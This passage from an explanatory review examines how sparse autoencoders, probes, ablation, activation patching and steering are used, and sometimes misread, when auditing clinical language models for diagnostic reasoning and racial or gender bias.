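A labelling model given 32 tokens can't use a phrase 200 tokens earlier, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on long contexts. An easy way to check for this dependence is to keep the sentence about cocaine, change the patient's race at the top of the note, and see whether the activation at "cocaine" changes. One can also put the same sentence into an unrelated note. If the activation changes with the earlier text, the label is wrong or at least incomplete.

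### One concept, several latents

Training can also leave an SAE latent inactive on some inputs that contain its concept, and the latent's strongest examples don't reveal these gaps. Suppose a language model represents hypertension with a direction w₁ and adds a second direction, w₂, when the hypertension is gestational. Notes about ordinary hypertension then produce the activation w₁, and notes about gestational hypertension produce w₁ + w₂. The dictionary that is easiest to interpret would have one latent for each direction, with both active on the gestational notes.

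But SAE training penalizes active latents. If the second latent's direction becomes w₁ + w₂, that latent can reconstruct a gestational note by itself. If p is the probability of an ordinary hypertension note and q is the probability of a gestational one, the average number of active latents falls from p + 2q to p + q, and the reconstruction is just as good. The general hypertension latent is now inactive on every gestational note, which is called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated it in a toy model after finding the same pattern in real SAEs, where latents that tracked a word's first letter were inactive on particular words beginning with that letter.

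*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are calculated by comparing latents with the directions that probes find, so they depend partly on the probes. The review also notes that a latent's top examples can remain precise while the latent misses other cases entirely. An analyst who relied on the hypertension latent in the example might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat gestational hypertension as a kind of hypertension.

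A related problem is splitting, in which a larger dictionary may replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general is then left, even if that is the category the model uses.

The same paper describes an opposite tendency that may matter more for claims about bias. An SAE can use one fewer active latent by learning "red triangle" as one unit instead of "red" and "triangle" separately. If a disease and a patient group often appear together in the SAE's training text, it could combine them too, even if the language model represents them separately. The resulting latent would look like a clinical association inside the model. The race latent in Gemma 2, which is active both on "African-American"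 and on gestational hypertension, could partly result from this, and its top excerpts can't show whether it does.

Training a second SAE on the same data may also produce different latents (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, 2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). A claim about a single latent should therefore hold when the SAE is retrained and when its size changes. It also helps to measure how often the latent is active on each subtype of the concept, and to examine groups of latents that tend to be active together, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls feature families.

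### The best of 16,000

Searching a whole dictionary for the latent that best matches a concept will turn up a good match even if no latent is related to the concept. If 16,000 unrelated latents were each tested at the usual 5% significance level, about 800 would pass the test by chance.

The size of the best correlation is also misleading. Suppose a researcher has 60 notes, half of which mention cocaine, and 16,000 latents that vary independently of cocaine and of each other. A latent's AUROC will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The highest of the 16,000 will be about four standard deviations above that, at 0.80. With 1,000 notes in each group, the highest would be only about 0.55. These figures are rough because real latents are correlated with one another and often silent, but in a small clinical dataset some latents can clearly score high by chance. Researchers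 can correct for this by choosing the latent on one set of notes and measuring it on another, or by shuffling the concept labels and repeating the entire search many times.

### Probes and correlated concepts

Probes avoid some of the problems with single latents, but they can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to catch one version of this problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label and tested whether a probe could learn those labels. If it can, its success on a real property may be due to memorization.

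A probe that passes this test may still detect a property that the model doesn't use to produce its output. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on tasks where a linguistic property was useless, and found that probes could detect the property in the activations anyway. Also in 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and found that how easily a probe could detect a property did not predict how much removing it hurt the model's performance.

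The problem is worse in medicine because concepts such as age, income, illness and employment vary together. A probe for one can therefore succeed by detecting another. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

ICON starts with a table of annotated concepts, including the outcome, for a set of inputs. It finds the weighted combination of concepts that varies most closely with some combination of the layer's activations, subtracts the pair, and repeats the search on what remains. It then divides the variance that each pair explains among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight goes first, and each later concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. The shares and the unexplained remainder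 σ² add up to 1:

Imp(c₁) + Imp(c₂) + … + Imp(outcome) + σ² = 1

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images where they knew the right answer. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images and therefore none on the models. Across 90 trained models, the importance of irrelevant concepts, as measured by linear probes, rose 8- to 12-fold as their correlation with a relevant concept went from 0 to 0.6. When measured by ICON, it rose at most 1.2-fold. ICON's estimates were also closer to the truth overall in the internal layers, although ordinary multiple regression did slightly better on the models' final output.

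They then trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without microscope-lens artifacts, so it couldn't have learned to rely on them. They audited it on sets of photographs where they had inserted such an artifact into some of the melanoma images and no others. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of importance the probe assigned to the artifact rose to as much as 12%, while the share ICON assigned stayed below 1% in the last two layers. When they instead trained a classifier with the artifact in 90% of its melanoma images, ICON assigned the artifact 43% at the output.

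One model predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A probe pointed to sex, body mass index, addiction history and binge drinking itself, while ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on a subsample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the result fits ICON's attribution better than the probe's findings.

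The other model estimated a person's age, with an average error of 2.9 years. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status highest. Older people are more likely to be retired, so one can guess employment status from the age estimate alone. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined. A separate statistical test held age and the other leading concepts fixed. It found no significant link between the model's output and employment status, sex or income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

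ICON's low rate of false positives comes partly from its rule for shared variance. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns all of the shared variance to the stronger one, so it may attribute almost no variance to a concept that the model uses a little. ICON also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and it can only evaluate annotated concepts.

More fundamentally, explaining a layer's activations is different from explaining its effect on the output. In the invented model with a race feature r and a cocaine feature c, ICON would correctly give r no share of the output. But it could give r a share of the layer that contains it, because r varies from note to note there. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through the layers to see whether it reaches the output. They describe the method as observational and advise checking its findings with further tests.

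### Active on the case, silent at the answer

Most measurements so far record whether a latent is active somewhere in a text. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, show why the location matters. They gave 60 patient messages to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B and asked how soon the patient should seek care. The options were to monitor at home, see a doctor in a few weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room. In one format, the model answered freely. In the other, the same message was followed by a block of 50 to 60 tokens that listed the options as A to D, and the model had to answer with a letter.

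Using letters lowered the 4B model's accuracy from 72% to 55% and raised the 12B model's from 72% to 82%. Qwen scored 75% with letters and 68% with free text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These scores are less impressive than they look because half the cases had two acceptable answers, and always choosing "within 24–48 hours" would score 63%.

The researchers picked three medical latents in a late layer of each model. For the 12B model and Qwen, a latent had to be active on at least 70% of the patient messages and at most 10% of 30 everyday questions on subjects such as puppies and sourdough. They later analyzed the same patient messages, which they acknowledge as a weakness. For the 4B model, they reused latents an earlier project had found by comparing medical and non-medical exam questions in three languages.

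The latents were plausible but far from complete detectors of medical text. Their activation peaked inside the patient's message at least 98% of the time, for instance on "blood" in a white blood cell count. All 60 cases were medical, but in the 4B model the three latents were active in both formats on only 30, 44 and 26 of them.

The medical latents had an activation of exactly zero at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, from which the model produces its answer letter, in all 60 cases and all three models. Recording each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, as Ahsan and Wallace did with discharge summaries, would have hidden these zeros.

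The researchers calculated that the medical latents contributed nothing to the letter scores, while latents that peaked on the option block accounted for over 91% of the total in both Gemma models. This calculation covers only the direct path from the final token's latents to the letters, so it doesn't show that the models ignore the medical content when they pick a letter. Later layers can still use attention to fetch information from the patient's message. The researchers also applied a natural language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation, to the final token in the 12B model. Every description was mainly about the multiple-choice format but also mentioned medical content.

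Some evidence suggests that the silent latents affect the model's answers. In the earlier project, ablating the 4B model's medical latents substantially lowered its accuracy on medical exam questions and did not change its accuracy on non-medical ones. Those questions were also multiple-choice, but they tested knowledge instead of triage.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether a case's acceptable answers included the emergency room. The table gives the AUROC with letters and then with free text:

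| Model | Probe on the patient's message | Probe on the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

The two formats give nearly the same result on the patient's message. This is almost guaranteed because the option block comes after the message and information in these models flows only forward, so the block can't affect how the model processes the message. The fall at the final token is more interesting, but the comparison is uneven because the probe on the message could use each latent's highest value over the whole text, while the probe at the final token could use only the values at that token.

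Qwen's result shows how a failed probe can mislead. At the final token, the probe did no better than chance. Yet Qwen's answers were correct in 62% of the cases that called for monitoring at home and in 86% of those where the most urgent acceptable answer was 24–48 hours, which required some information about urgency. That information may have been in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, since the probe used SAE latents and Qwen's SAE had a reconstruction error of about 34%. Or later layers may have retrieved it from the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their probes show what can be read from a layer, not what the model uses, and they plan to patch activations at the final token next.

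### What correlations are good for

Looking for correlations can still be the right way to start. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong task. A researcher who already knows which concept she wants to detect doesn't need an SAE to find it. In one evaluation of 113 text classification tasks that the paper cites, probes trained on SAE latents did no better than probes trained on the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

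A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more useful when a researcher doesn't know which concepts to look for. In studies that Peng and colleagues cite as successes, researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict which headlines attract readers or which party a congressional speaker belongs to. Peng and colleagues suggest using the same approach to find unexpected predictors of health outcomes, or concepts that bias a model's answers. If the aim is only to learn which themes in clinical notes predict readmission, a correlation that holds up on new notes is enough, whether or not any language model uses the latent that led to it.

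The argument also applies, though less strongly, to claims about what a model does. Few people would have thought to check whether a race latent is active on a passage about a patient's son in prison. Ahsan and Wallace's list of excerpts points to a possible association, which one can test directly by adding or removing the son's imprisonment in a set of notes and seeing whether the model's answers about the patient change. That test would work just as well if the latent's label were wrong.

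## What does removing or swapping a feature show?

Editing a note shows whether the model's answer depends on what the note says. To test whether that dependence passes through a particular feature, a researcher has to change the feature itself, which requires choosing a new value for it.

### Four replacement values

Suppose a model estimates a pregnant patient's risk of gestational hypertension, and a researcher suspects that a latent labelled "African-American patient" affects the estimate. She has four common choices:

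| Method | Replacement value | What would the model answer if the latent... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | were inactive? |
| Mean ablation | its average over many notes | had the same typical value on every note? |
| Resampling | its value on another note, drawn at random | varied independently of the note? |
| Matched patching | its value on a copy of the note with a different race | had the value that goes with the other race? |

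Zero is the simplest replacement value and the most criticized. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal to later parts of the model. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance under zero ablation. These criticisms concern attention heads and MLP layers, whose outputs are almost never zero. An SAE latent is zero on most tokens, so zero is a more natural value for it, but it can still be unnatural at a particular token. If the latent is always active on the word "African-American", setting it to zero there creates a combination that ordinary notes never produce.

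Mean ablation preserves whatever the feature contributes equally to every note. Zeroing a latent that is 3 on all clinical notes might ruin the model's answers, but setting it to its mean would change nothing. This is convenient for explaining only the differences between patients, but misleading for testing whether the model's answers depend on the latent at all. The mean can also be a value that no note has. If a latent is 4 on a tenth of the notes and 0 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 0.4 everywhere.

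Resampling inserts a value that the model actually produced, but the value may contradict the rest of the note, as when a pregnancy latent's value from an obstetric note replaces its value in a note about prostate cancer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing. In their account, a replacement can harm a prediction by deleting information about the input, or by inserting false information that makes the model treat the input as a different one or as unlike any it has seen. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the feature.

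Matched patching reduces spoofing because the inserted value agrees with nearly everything else in the note. But if the latent has the same value in both versions of the note, the patch does nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on that value. The method also requires pairs of texts that match almost token for token, which Li and Janson consider difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks.

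To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson computed the constant replacement value that does the least damage to the model's predictions on average. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, so they attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 18% of the damage from resampling and 33% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component was therefore a reaction to the replacement value. The percentages may not apply to clinical latents, because the test used one task in one small, old model and the components were whole heads and layers. They are still a good reason to repeat an ablation with a second replacement value,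 as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does.

### Dependence is less than it seems

If ablating a feature changes the output, and general damage to the model isn't the reason, then the output depends on that feature for those inputs. This doesn't confirm the feature's label, because ablation removes a direction and everything that direction represents. The race latent in the smaller Gemma model is active on gestational hypertension as well as on "African-American", so ablating it could change an estimate of hypertension risk by removing a clinical fact.

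Nor does it show that the association between race and the answer runs through the feature. Take another invented model, where p is 1 if the patient is pregnant and r is 1 if the note describes her as Black:

logit = −2 + 3p + 0.5·p·r

For a pregnant patient, the logit is 1.00 if the note describes her as white and 1.50 if it describes her as Black, a racial gap of 0.50. Ablating p gives −2 in both cases, so the gap disappears, even though p is 1 in both versions of the note and carries no information about race. Pregnancy is a condition under which race affects the answer in this model. Ablating r also removes the gap, so a researcher who compared only the gap before and after ablation couldn't tell which feature carries race.

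### Holding the feature at its original value

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause has its effect, suggests a better test:

1. Run the model on the original note. Record the feature's value at every token and the logit difference, L_original.
2. Change the patient attribute in the text and run the model again to get L_changed.
3. Run the model on the changed note once more, but hold the feature at the values recorded in step 1. This gives L_held.

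The mediated share is the part of the change in output that disappears:

mediated share = (L_changed − L_held) / (L_changed − L_original)

Suppose L_original is 1.00 for a note that describes the patient as white, and L_changed is 1.50 for the same note with "African-American" in place of "white". The gap is 0.50. With the race latent held at its original values, the logit difference for the changed note is 1.45, so the gap falls to 0.45. The mediated share is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The other 90% reaches the output by other routes, perhaps through other latents or through the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

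In the model with the pregnancy feature, the test gives the right answer for both features. Holding p at its original value changes nothing because p was already 1, so p's share is 0%. Holding r at 0 removes the whole gap, so r's share is 100%.

The researcher has to align the two versions of a note before copying values across, because "African-American" may take up more tokens than "white", which shifts every later token. With many notes, it is safer to divide the average reduction by the average gap than to average the ratios from each note, because a note with almost no gap can produce a very large ratio. If the gap favors Black patients on some notes and white patients on others, the average hides this, so the two groups of notes need separate figures.

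Ahsan and Wallace come close to this test by measuring the racial gap before and after ablation. Setting the race latents to zero in both versions of a note also stops the latents from carrying a difference between the versions. The 10% reduction in the gap for uterine fibroids is therefore a rough estimate of the share that the latents mediate, as long as zeroing them did not also change how strongly the model responded to race by other routes, as ablating p does in the invented model.

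### Why the shares of several features need not add up

A researcher who finds ten latents with a share of 10% each might conclude that she has explained the whole association. That would be true only if their effects simply added together. In the table, changing the patient's race in the text switches two features, a and b, from 0 to 1:

| Effect on the output | Share of a | Share of b | Share with both held |
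|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3·a + 0.2·b | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5·max(a, b) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5·a·b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row either feature alone is enough, and in the third both are needed, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits. Two features can also each have a share of 100% because one lies downstream of the other, so the researcher has measured the same route twice. Shares can fall below 0% or above 100%. If one feature raises the output by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.3, their shares of the resulting 0.5 are 160% and −60%.

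It is hard to say in general how far real models depart from the first row. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, cite a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. The only reliable way to measure the share of a group of latents is to hold them all at once.

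### Inserting gender and race

In the earlier study that found gender easy to locate, Ahsan and colleagues patched whole MLP activations instead of single latents. The experiments below used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. When asked for patient vignettes, the model described a woman in 98% of those about sarcoidosis and 94% of those about multiple sclerosis. In American studies, women make up about 64% of sarcoidosis patients and 76% of multiple sclerosis patients.

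They took the MLP activation at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it into the vignette prompt, one token and one layer at a time. They scored each site by how much the insertion raised the probability of "Male":

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The best site was the last piece of the condition's name, at layer 18. Inserting the activation there unchanged did not make the patients male, but multiplying it by two or more made all of them male, with little effect on fluency. The result therefore combines patching and steering, since the model received a stronger "male" activation than the source sentence had produced.

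A swap between two medical prompts gives cleaner evidence because the prompts differed only in the condition. When Ahsan and colleagues inserted the activation for "preeclampsia" into a request for a patient with colon cancer, the share of women rose from 8% to 96% without any scaling. With scaling, the activation for "prostate" also worked outside medicine, changing the pronouns in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers whom the model had described as women.

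Race was harder to change. The model described 69% of its sarcoidosis patients as Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients as Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% of patients in the United States. Insertions had some effect at several tokens, in both early layers (around 4) and middle layers (around 18 to 20). But changing a single layer shifted these shares much less than it had for gender, even with scaling. Inserting race at up to five neighboring layers on each side worked better. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of race is more dispersed. This is plausible, but the weak effect could also mean that the inserted activation captured race poorly.

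They then moved to a clinical question. They took 1,000 hospital courses of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they inserted the gender or race activation into the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at double strength:

| Comparison | Difference in "at risk" answers, inserted activation | Difference when the prompt states the attribute |
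|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white | 8.3 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The two methods agree for gender, but for race the inserted activation had about twice the effect of the words. The first column averages over four wordings of the question, and the variation among them may explain the difference. If the difference is real, the doubled activation affects the model in a way that describing a patient as Black does not. Ahsan and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because models can have implicit biases that don't appear when a prompt states the patient's race outright. But we can't tell from an insertion whether it revealed a hidden bias or exaggerated the input. Two of the four wordings also made the model state the patient's gender or race, so either the activation or the written word could have changed the answer.

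In a final test, the model listed possible diagnoses for two medical education cases, one used to compare genders and the other to compare races. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comparison used 500 lists for a single case, so the significance doesn't show whether the differences would hold in other cases.

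These experiments show that demographic activations can change clinical answers, but not what share of the effect of stating a patient's gender passes through those activations. To measure that share, a researcher would state the gender in the note, hold the activation at layer 18 at its value from a gender-neutral version of the note, and see how much of the 3.6 points remains.

### Suppressing preeclampsia

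The best-known medical example of removing a feature comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both of which point to preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy.

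The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the researchers found active features that respond in other texts to the word, to the condition's symptoms, or to discussions of it. They grouped these features by hand. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the model's MLP layers with 30 million interpretable units. The researchers used it to graph how the features appeared to influence one another. In the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features, and the preeclampsia features promoted the two symptoms. The graph also contained an alternative diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

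The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. When they inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for the associated symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. The new answer is more informative than a drop in the old answer's probability, because random damage would be unlikely to produce a sensible question about the second most plausible disease. The change in the symptom features is weaker evidence, because the researchers' method forces some effects on intermediate features to match the graph. They consider effects on the output the most important check.

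Inhibiting a feature in this paper can also go further than removing it. In the introductory example about state capitals, the researchers clamp features to a negative multiple of their original value. If they did the same to the preeclampsia features, the result shows the effect of pushing the model away from preeclampsia, and setting the features to zero might have had a smaller effect.

The experiment used one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues show graphs for three more cases but report no inhibition experiments on them. In one, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they can't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They call the work "a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms, and say it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. They do claim that a model's internal diagnostic reasoning can sometimes be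 broken down into legible steps. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

The result supports the view that the suggested question depends on the preeclampsia features for that prompt. Removing the pregnancy from the text and applying the hold-fixed test could measure how much of the link between pregnancy and the question passes through those features.

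### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

Even a matched swap with a real value can succeed for the wrong reason. The toy network that Makelov and colleagues built in 2023 to show this takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network uses only h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output an input of 5 would normally give, but the patch produced it by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which no ordinary input does. The result therefore doesn't show that the direction normally carries the input to the output.

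The mediated share can have the same problem. If the input changes from 1 to 5 and the researcher holds this direction at its original value, the hidden values become (3, −2, 5) and the output is 1. The entire change in the output disappears, so the direction gets a share of 100% even though it plays no part in the ordinary computation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They used distributed alignment search, which optimizes a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. The table gives the FLDD, the fractional decrease in logit difference that Ahsan and Wallace also used. A value above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the other name:

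| What they patched | In an MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant later computation. In the MLP layer, removing this part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there, since every earlier contribution at that token passes through the stream and so cannot bypass the patch.

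In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions facts about how networks represent things, and they argue that the test for a disconnected part also rules out sound directions. The toy network uses the direction h₃, yet when they remove h₃'s disconnected part, the same patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

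That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along a direction of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because both directions reduce to the only one in the toy network that affects the output. The toy example is too small to show whether the test works.

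Researchers also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently shifts half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. They concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think this is less likely. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction that changed about 70% of answers.

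Later researchers have accepted that the problem is real and studied how common it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a model that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences behavior under an intervention. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which successful swaps had relied on them. On one task, the models had to complete phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the search could use planted pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps it found got more than half of their effect from those pathways.

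Results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred their search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures could be undercounts.

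A clinical latent from an SAE is probably at less risk than a direction found by such a search, because SAE training optimizes for reconstruction, regardless of the effect on the model's answer. The risk returns if a researcher tries thousands of latents and keeps the one whose perturbation changes the diagnosis most. A latent can also combine the two halves of the toy example if its encoder responds to a harmless correlate of race and its decoder direction disturbs something the model normally leaves unchanged. To check for this, a researcher can swap the whole residual stream at the same token between the two versions of the note. If that barely changes the answer but swapping one latent changes it a lot, the latent's effect probably comes from a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

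## What does amplifying a feature show?

A steering experiment gives a feature a value that the model did not compute from the note, and often the note never mentions the concept. If the answer changes, the model's later layers can turn activation along the feature's direction into that answer. This is evidence of sufficiency, and it is informative because amplifying many latents has no useful effect. But it doesn't test whether the note activates the feature in the first place. On ordinary notes, the concept may activate it too weakly to affect the answer, or not at all. The belligerence result in the race study has this gap.

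### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a researcher amplifies a latent labelled "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether the patient is at risk of a stroke. The later layers may now represent the patient as having atrial fibrillation, which makes "Yes" more likely through the model's learned association between the rhythm and strokes. Alternatively, the latent's direction may raise the score of the word "Yes" for any question, which would not involve a clinical association.

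Reversing the question helps separate the part of the shift that comes from the feature's meaning, s, from the part that favors "Yes" whatever the question, t. On "Is the patient at risk of a stroke?", steering changes the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" by s + t. On "Is the patient free of stroke risk?", it changes it by −s + t. If the two shifts are 3.0 and 2.0, then t is 2.5 and s is 0.5, so most of the apparent effect is unrelated to strokes. This calculation assumes that the two parts add up and that both wordings engage the association equally. An unrelated question, such as whether the patient is left-handed, gives a rough check because its shift should be close to t. With multiple-choice answers, the researcher can shuffle the answer letters instead.

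The wording of a prompt can also change how much steering appears to do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reanalyzes an experiment in which researchers amplified a sentiment circuit in Gemma-2-2B under four prompt templates. The gain in F1, a measure of classification performance, was 37 points with the worst template and 3 points with the best. Without steering, the best template scored 86.4, higher than the two worst templates scored with steering (82.5 and 83.5). Depending on the template, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the circuit was decisive or that it hardly mattered.

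Researchers can also check whether steering activates the concepts that should link the steered feature to the answer. If steering makes the model represent atrial fibrillation, later latents for blood thinners or an irregular pulse should become more active, and the model should name the rhythm when asked about it. Researchers can then hold those latents at their unsteered values and see whether the answer about stroke still changes.

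She should also record the latent's values at the same kind of token in notes that mention atrial fibrillation, and steer only within that range. She can then compare the effect of steering with that of adding "history of atrial fibrillation" to the note. If the words raise the logit difference by 0.4 and steering raises it by 3.0, steering has some effect on the model that the words don't.

A direction that passes all these checks is good evidence that the model has learned the association. But the model may still process ordinary mentions of atrial fibrillation through other latents. Holding the latent fixed while changing the text, as described in the previous section, measures how much of an ordinary mention's effect passes through it.

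### Latents that detect and latents that write

Researchers usually choose a latent for steering because it is active on the relevant text. Arad and colleagues devised two scores to test whether this is a good way to choose. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the logit lens, a technique that converts the direction directly into a value for each token.

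The input score is calculated from 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent. Each sentence has a token where the latent's activation peaks, and the score is the fraction of these peak tokens that appear in the list of 20.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer hard, adding ten times the activation of the strongest latent. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, the calculation is

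P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

They scored 100 random latents from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models that Ahsan and Wallace used. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Only a few latents scored high on both, and even those tended to promote words that commonly accompany the listed words. For example, steering with a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses".

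In one example from Arad and colleagues, a latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Arad and colleagues count this as a failure because the latent doesn't produce its own word. But it resembles the first route in the stroke example, in which steering evokes a concept and the model produces what it has learned to associate with that concept. A researcher studying clinical associations who kept only latents with high output scores might therefore discard the most relevant ones.

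Selecting latents by output score does help make a model write about a chosen topic. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

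AxBench is a more independent test because another language model grades the text. Arad and colleagues report that their selected latents score two to three times higher than AxBench's published results. Part of this improvement is not due to selection, because their own rerun of the benchmark without selection also scored higher than the published results. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

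*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why correlations are a poor guide to interventions. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in some directions and not in others. Two models can behave identically on every ordinary prompt but respond differently when their activations are pushed in one of those other directions. A score calculated from ordinary prompts alone therefore can't determine how large the effect of such a push is, or even whether it raises or lowers the output.

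The model's gradient supplies the missing information. It is the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. If Δ is the planned change to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output, the predicted effect is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F

In the invented model from the first section, the gradient for the race feature r is zero on all 1,000 notes. From this, a researcher could correctly predict that ablating r does nothing, and could see that the large effect of steering r to 4 comes from values that r never reaches in the notes.

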